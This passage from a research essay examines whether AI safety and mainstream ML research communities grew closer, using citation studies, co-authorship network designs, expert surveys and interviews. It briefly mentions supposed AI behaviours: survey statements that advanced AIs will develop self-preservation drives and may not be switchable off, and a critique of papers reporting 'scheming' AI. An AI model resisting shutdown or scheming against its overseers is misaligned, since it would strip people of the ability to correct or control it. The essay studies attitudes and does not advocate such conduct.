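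Companies may hold back some kinds of work more than others, which can raise the share of their papers with university co-authors even if they collaborate no more than before. For example, a company team might complete 100 projects a year, 20 of them with university researchers. At first it publishes everything, so 20% of its papers have a university co-author. Later it publishes only 20 of its 80 internal projects but still publishes all the joint ones, because academics need publications. Half of its papers now have a university co-author, though the number of joint projects hasn't changed.

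A steady bias would matter less for a trend, since it would affect the first and last years equally. But publishing habits have changed, with forum authors moving towards conferences and some companies becoming more secretive. A study could partly check for this by calculating the trend with and without forum posts and company reports, but it can't include unreleased work.

### References chosen by language models

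Authors who let language models suggest references do not always check them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) found fabricated citations in at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with references to nonexistent work at three NLP conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. Half of these papers were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences. Neither figure includes the real references that a model picked, which are probably much more common.

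AI models could make two literatures look connected by citing the same papers in both. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic prefer the same papers. The researchers collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. In each of 120 trials, a model saw the titles and abstracts of 30 randomly chosen papers and wrote a short review or position piece that cited at most ten. The researchers invented the authors' names, reassigned the years and hid the citation counts, so that these details couldn't reveal a paper's reputation.

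The 12 most cited papers received 23.3–30.2% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% under random choice. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although it was shown each paper about 30 times. The models largely favoured the same papers, with an average correlation of about 0.7 between their preferences, so even the best mixture of models kept about 55% of the average model's excess concentration.

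Eight human experts made selections for 53 of the trials and had no clear shared favourites. The 12 papers they cited most received 18.9% of their citations, against 18.7% expected by chance in that smaller sample. However, one expert did 41 of the 53 trials, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much experts vary.

The models' agreement is a particular problem for bibliographic coupling, which counts the references two papers share. Given the same 30 papers, two of the leading models produced reference lists that overlapped about twice as much as they would by chance. A safety researcher and an ML researcher who asked different models for references could therefore have similar bibliographies without reading any more of each other's work.

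The effect on direct citations between safety and ML is harder to predict. The models favoured core methods and theory over applied work, so they might favour some safety papers over others. The experiment also covered only one topic and did not test how models search for papers or which suggestions authors keep.

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared citations suggested by language models with those chosen by human authors. They took 1,746 NLP papers from 2025, removed each sentence containing a citation, and asked six models to write a replacement and name the papers it should cite. They located the authors in a co-authorship network of 2.1 million researchers. Human authors often cited people close to them in this network, while the models tended to suggest people further away. If authors accepted such suggestions, citations between separate communities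 could increase without any new contact between them.

The models also tended to cite older papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the ones human authors chose. Any additional citations to safety research might therefore go mostly to a few famous papers. About 19% of the human citations contrasted the cited work with the author's own or disagreed with it, compared with 11–17% of the models' citations. Researchers who judge relations between the communities by the tone of their citations could mistake the models' less critical citations for growing goodwill.

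Evidence from published research points partly in the opposite direction. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared what researchers cited before and after their abstracts first showed signs of AI-assisted writing. Relative to similar researchers who showed no such signs, they began to cite work that was about four months newer and had slightly fewer citations. The results may differ because people reject many of a model's suggestions, or because early users wanted help with prose more than with references. The data end in June 2024, before models that could search the literature at length arrived, and Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

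Another problem is that some of the difference between AI users and non-users reflects who chooses to use AI. In *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) studied 71,133 authors who published every year from 2023 to 2026. Those with fewer signs of AI use than expected cited older work from fewer subfields, but they had already done so before 2023.

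The total effect on citations between safety and ML could be positive or negative. Co-authorship is a more reliable measure for recent years because researchers still choose their own collaborators.

### A better design

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) faced a similar problem with the United States and China in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*. They used about two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and another 1.2 million papers that cited them. For each year, they built one network of joint papers between countries and another of citations between countries.

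Raw counts favour large countries. In 2021 France wrote 198 papers with Italy and only 52 with Tunisia, but those 52 were almost 15% of Tunisia's international collaborations, while the 198 were about 5% of Italy's. Gallo and colleagues therefore generated 500 random networks for each year. On average, these kept each country's number of partners and its total number of collaborations or citations, but were otherwise as random as possible. The researchers then calculated:

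z = (observed ties − average in the random networks) / standard deviation in the random networks

The United States and China have collaborated more than any other pair of countries since 2008, and their number of joint papers has risen steadily. But the number expected from each country's total collaborations was higher and rose faster. From 2000 to 2021 the z-score, which compares the actual number with the expected one, fell for both joint papers and citations, so by this measure the two countries grew further apart.

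Gallo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second null model, which swapped ties at random while keeping each country's total exactly the same. The United States and China still diverged. The main analysis had also found six countries, including France, Canada and Japan, that were moving closer to both, but the second analysis found none. Gallo and colleagues trust the first model more because the swapping method has trouble shuffling very strong ties. Still, a claim that certain people or institutions bridge safety and ML should hold under more than one null model.

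The z-score also needs care because it measures how surprising a difference is, not how large. Suppose the standard deviation of the number of ties across random networks is the square root of the expected number. Then z is −2 if there are 80 ties when chance predicts 100, but −20 if there are 8,000 when chance predicts 10,000, even though both counts are 20% below expectation. Because safety is a fast-growing field, a study should also report the ratio of observed to expected ties.

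Applying the design to safety and ML would require several changes:

- The study would have to divide both communities into topics, such as interpretability, agent foundations, computer vision and translation. Gallo and colleagues counted only ties between countries. In a network of just two communities, each one's total would equal the number of ties between them, so the random networks would on average reproduce the observed number exactly.
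- It would need the ordinary ML papers that earlier studies discarded, as well as preprints, forum posts and company reports. It would have to match different versions of the same work, so that a post that became a conference paper counted once.
- An author's address gives a country, but no such record exists for "safety researcher". The study would need a narrow and a broad definition, and would have to label co-authors in a way that avoids built-in homophily.
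- The null model should shuffle the topics of papers, not the labels of authors or individual ties.
- Gallo and colleagues followed countries, so their results don't show whether individual researchers changed. A study of safety would have to follow people, and separate established researchers from those who arrived from ML and those new to research.
- Citations from safety to ML and from ML to safety should be separate, with self-citations removed and the years before 2023 analysed on their own.
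- The same calculation for another young, fast-growing ML specialty would show whether any trend was particular to safety.

The best evidence that the communities had moved closer would be an increase, relative to chance, in papers that people who worked on safety before 2020 wrote with ML researchers. The increase should appear under both definitions and be larger than in the comparison specialty. If only newcomers to safety had more ties, the field would have grown by recruiting from ML. If only citations increased, and only after 2022, language models might be a cause.

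The early field was so small that even this study might miss a small change. Suppose it followed 100 established researchers, and 10% of their ties were to ML researchers. A person's ties often come from the same few papers, so the 100 people might provide only about 100 independent observations. The margin of error on the 10% would then be about six percentage points either way. An increase to 30% would be easy to detect, but an increase to 13% could be due to chance.

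## What surveys and interviews show about the cultural gap

The cultural gap people complain about consists of differences in beliefs, vocabulary, standards and trust. These differences affect co-authorship and citations only indirectly, since researchers can write a paper together while disagreeing about why it matters, or share an outlook without ever having met. Several projects have asked researchers about these differences directly.

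### Do ML researchers want more safety research?

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors from the main ML conferences since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which contacted 1,634 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) repeated most of the questions in summer 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the October 2023 survey, which added authors from three more conferences and a journal.

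Each time, AI Impacts asked some respondents how much more or less society should prioritise AI safety research than it does now. It also summarised Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system may pursue exactly the objective it was given and produce something nobody wants. Respondents then compared this problem, known as the alignment problem, with other problems in AI.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
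|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Want society to prioritise safety research more | 48% | 69% | 70% |
| Call alignment very important or among the field's most important problems | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| Think alignment is harder than other AI problems | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| Think it is more valuable to work on than other AI problems | 8% | 27% | – |

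(AI Impacts later gave the 48% as 49%. The answer that became "very important" appears simply as "important" in the 2016 results.)

ML researchers' views of safety research became much more favorable between 2016 and 2022 but hardly changed in the following year. The 2022 survey closed in August, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the shift came before chatbots made AI risk a popular subject. The share of researchers who ranked alignment among the most important problems in the field even fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2023.

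The 70% figure is hard to compare across years because the question refers to current priorities. Someone who thinks 5% of AI research should be about safety would ask for more when the share is 1% and for less when it is 6%, without having changed their mind. This probably made little difference between 2022 and 2023, when safety was still a tiny part of the conferences, but it could matter a great deal in a survey today.

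Support for safety research also does not imply support for the safety community. AI Impacts defined safety research as anything aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, and its examples included interpretability and formal verification as well as long-term existential risk. A respondent who wanted more work on formal verification but had no interest in existential risk would count towards the 70%.

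The answers about alignment are more specific and less enthusiastic. In 2022, 58% of respondents thought alignment was at least a very important problem, but only 27% thought it was more valuable to work on than other problems, and 40% thought it was less valuable. Many ML researchers evidently agreed that somebody should solve it but saw no reason to change their own research. This fits the conference record, where work on the theory of goal-directed systems barely grew while work on attacking and training language models grew rapidly.

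In 2023, AI Impacts also asked 671 people how far concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. About 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". Grace and colleagues suggest that the respondents may have been thinking of the general public.

Answers to an earlier version of the question suggest that some of the criticism would also apply to the safety community. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), 74 people described the most important misunderstandings. The most common was underestimating how far away human-level AI is (13 people), followed by expecting AI to control us or come into conflict with us (11 people). Many safety researchers expect human-level AI soon and expect this kind of control or conflict. An ML researcher can therefore want more safety research but think the safety community's main worry is mistaken.

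### Who answered, and whether they changed their minds

About 85% of the people contacted in 2023 didn't reply. Suppose that those who wanted more safety research were twice as likely to answer as everyone else. If their true share is x, their share of the answers would be:

2x / (2x + 1 − x) = 0.70, so x = 0.54

A fairly strong bias would therefore still leave a small majority in favour. AI Impacts also kept its invitations vague, so people had little chance to decide whether to take part based on the subject. *Thousands of AI Authors* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025 journal version) reports that most groups responded at similar rates. In 2016, though, nonrespondents had been in the field longer than respondents (11.1 years against 8.6) and had many more citations, so senior researchers' views may be somewhat underrepresented.

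Each survey mostly reached different people, which is a larger problem for the trend. The rise from 48% to 69% could mean that ML researchers changed their minds, or that the many people who joined the field after 2016 already cared about safety.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that recontacted people who had answered in 2016. Their combined forecast for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing had moved from 2062 to 2076. Researchers contacted for the first time gave 2060, so a survey of new people alone would have suggested almost no change.

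AI Impacts recontacted earlier respondents in 2022 to allow the same comparison, but its published summary gives only the overall results on safety. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the respondents' outlook as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". A researcher could share that view of AI's future without trusting safety researchers or reading their work.

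### How much ML researchers know about safety

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether ML researchers knew the vocabulary of AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 (about 10%) took part. They rated their familiarity with four AI safety concepts and four general machine learning concepts, ranging from basic to specialised.

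| Level | Concept | Academics who had never heard of it or only heard of it | The same, all experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely known | Alignment problem (safety) | 30% | 33% |
| Widely known | Logistic regression (ML) | 0% | 2% |
| Field-specific | Scalable oversight (safety) | 63% | 58% |
| Field-specific | Instrumental convergence (safety) | 70% | 63% |
| Field-specific | Empirical risk minimisation (ML) | 26% | 43% |
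| Highly specialised | Coherent extrapolated volition (safety) | 80% | 77% |
| Highly specialised | Markov random fields (ML) | 44% | 41% |

Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but according to the results, this is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

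Many of the experts were also unfamiliar with parts of machine learning itself. More than 40% knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a textbook method for modelling how variables depend on one another. The fairest comparison is probably between concepts that Field placed at the same level, such as instrumental convergence and empirical risk minimisation, the principle of choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data. Among academics, 70% were unfamiliar with the first and 26% with the second.

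Scalable oversight was hardly better known than instrumental convergence, although *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists it as one of the field's problems. A paper can be widely cited without most of the field learning its terms. People may also know an idea by another name. For example, someone who trains one language model to check another's work is researching scalable oversight, but might never call it that.

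### Two clusters of opinion

Field also asked respondents how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. He used a language model to extract objections that AI experts had raised in 42 interviews by the researcher Vael Gates, and based the statements on those objections. He identified two world views from the answers, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

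People who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. Agreement that AIs would develop drives for self-preservation went with the view that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Average agreement differed by occupation, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

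| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
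| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

On these figures, the groups disagree most about how serious the danger is and whether an off switch would deal with it. They disagree much less about whether AIs will want to preserve themselves, and hardly anyone thinks safety work is a waste of time. But all the averages for safety researchers are exact sevenths (11/7 = 1.57, for example), which suggests they come from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had been on the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, so they may not be typical of safety researchers.

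The clusters also group statements rather than people. Field found them by linking any two answers with a correlation of at least 0.25. Answers would be correlated in the same way if experts were spread evenly along a scale from unworried to very worried, with no separate camps. Many respondents mixed the two views. At least 20% must have agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated (43% agreed) and that technical researchers should be concerned about them (77% agreed).

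Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. But the relationships are mostly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Some of this correlation could come from the safety researchers, who are both familiar with the concept and worried about AI risk.

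The direction of causation is also uncertain, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The same problem applies to AI Impacts' larger sample, in which respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median probability of 9% for human extinction or a similar disaster, while those who had thought little about it gave 5%.

Field's survey included an experiment that could help separate the two explanations. He randomly assigned participants to read either one of three short warnings about advanced technology or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk, then asked for their opinions again. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, one might expect reading Russell's argument to have more effect. But only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each passage,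 and they would learn much less from a few minutes of reading than from studying the literature.

Gates's interviews suggest that presentation matters. According to Field, Gates spoke to around 100 AI experts in 2022 and found that they preferred technical material by ML researchers to more philosophical writing. This is consistent with the citation map that showed philosophical work about AI risk apart from the ML clusters. Better-written papers wouldn't necessarily close the gap, because people can prefer a technical paper and still reject its conclusion.

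### Suspicion, and reasons for staying apart

The surveys contain little about trust, which comes up more in interviews. David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment, and the community concerned with existential risk, as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra compared academics' suspicion to how one feels about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She says safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, with no shortage of students. Applications to the MATS fellowship rose about twentyfold in three years.

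Krueger's 2023 forum post included three reasons safety researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing at ML venues: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write ML papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

These reasons would affect a co-authorship network differently as the field grew. Newcomers with ML degrees would solve the problem of not knowing how to write an ML paper, but researchers who are satisfied with their present colleagues would keep the same co-authors however many people joined. The number of safety papers at conferences could therefore increase with almost no change among the people Krueger was complaining about.

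The ethnography of the safety community that Navaie summarised describes more fully how a researcher can manage without academic ML. It argues that the community's forums, career advice, research papers and prize competitions reinforce one another and hold the community together. It also describes members working in companies, universities and policy organisations. If that is right, a study of employers could find, as the Columbia students did, that safety researchers mix freely across sectors, even though they share a distinct culture.

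The ethnography did not study mainstream ML in the same depth, though ML also has its own competitions, online discussions and habits of thought. One forum user said the ethnography's opening was hard to read and didn't state a main finding. This was more a complaint about academic writing than a rebuttal, but it shows how standards differ between the two audiences.

Defenders of insularity told Transformer that it saves time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for a new research team, said that taking on someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger.

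They can also point to problems with peer review. Reviewing is difficult and unpaid, and some overworked academics hand it to ChatGPT, a practice ICML has condemned in its rules. Adam Gleave, the founder of the non-profit FAR.AI, suggested that researchers have less reason to publish at a conference when their standing depends on "how many Twitter likes you get".

Speed is a good reason to post results early, but an author can still submit the paper afterwards. Safety researchers who don't submit mainly save the time it takes to write for outsiders and answer their objections. That time matters, especially to someone who expects AGI soon, but doing this work is also how an author learns about earlier research, as the dispute over mechanistic interpretability showed.

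Working with people one already trusts makes a small team more efficient, but it also makes its mistakes harder to notice. Transformer cites a group of researchers who compared studies of "scheming" AI with ape language research from fifty years ago, in which hopeful scientists read too much into the animals' behaviour. The researchers wrote that most papers reporting scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors who were already convinced that very powerful AI was near. A co-authorship network could test the claim that these authors overlap.

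Nearly everyone quoted in the article has worked on safety or close to it, so it includes little from ML researchers who ignore the subject. Much of the direct evidence also depends on one donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is Transformer's main funder and paid for the 2023 survey. Transformer still criticised the community its funder supports, but researchers with no connection to safety might have asked different questions.

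### Did the gap narrow after 2022?

Each kind of evidence implies a different test:

| Evidence | What one would expect if the gap had narrowed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' surveys | More ML researchers consider alignment very important | 58% in 2022, 54% in 2023 |
| Field's survey | ML researchers know more safety concepts than before | Unknown, as there was only one survey |
| Interviews | Academics report more interest and less suspicion | Krueger and Saphra both do |
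| Conference papers | Safety makes up a larger share | It does under a narrow definition, but not under every broad one |
| Co-authorship | Established safety researchers write with ML researchers more often, relative to chance | Unknown |

The surveys and the conference papers show change at different times. Most of the measured change in opinion had happened by the summer of 2022, when safety papers were still less than 1% of the total by Silva and Oduro's count. The number of safety papers multiplied from 2023 onwards, but the one comparison of attitudes from that period shows almost no change.

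A plausible explanation is that ML researchers had stayed away for reasons other than disapproval. By 2022 most of them already wanted more safety research, but few thought alignment was the most valuable problem to work on. Language models then created technical problems they could study with ordinary ML methods, and students and funders wanted the work done. People can respond to such incentives without adopting the safety community's beliefs or reading its forums. Saphra's account supports this explanation because she describes the subject's popularity, which does not necessarily mean that academics now trust the people they once found suspicious.

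Attitudes may also have changed after the surveys. AI systems improved greatly between October 2023 and the end of 2026, and an ML researcher who thought AGI was too distant to worry about in 2023 may not think so now. Putting Field's familiarity questions to researchers who have recently published safety papers would help to distinguish the two explanations. Those who work on jailbreaks but have never heard of instrumental convergence probably came for the technical problem, while those who know the older ideas well are more likely to have had some contact with the community that developed them.
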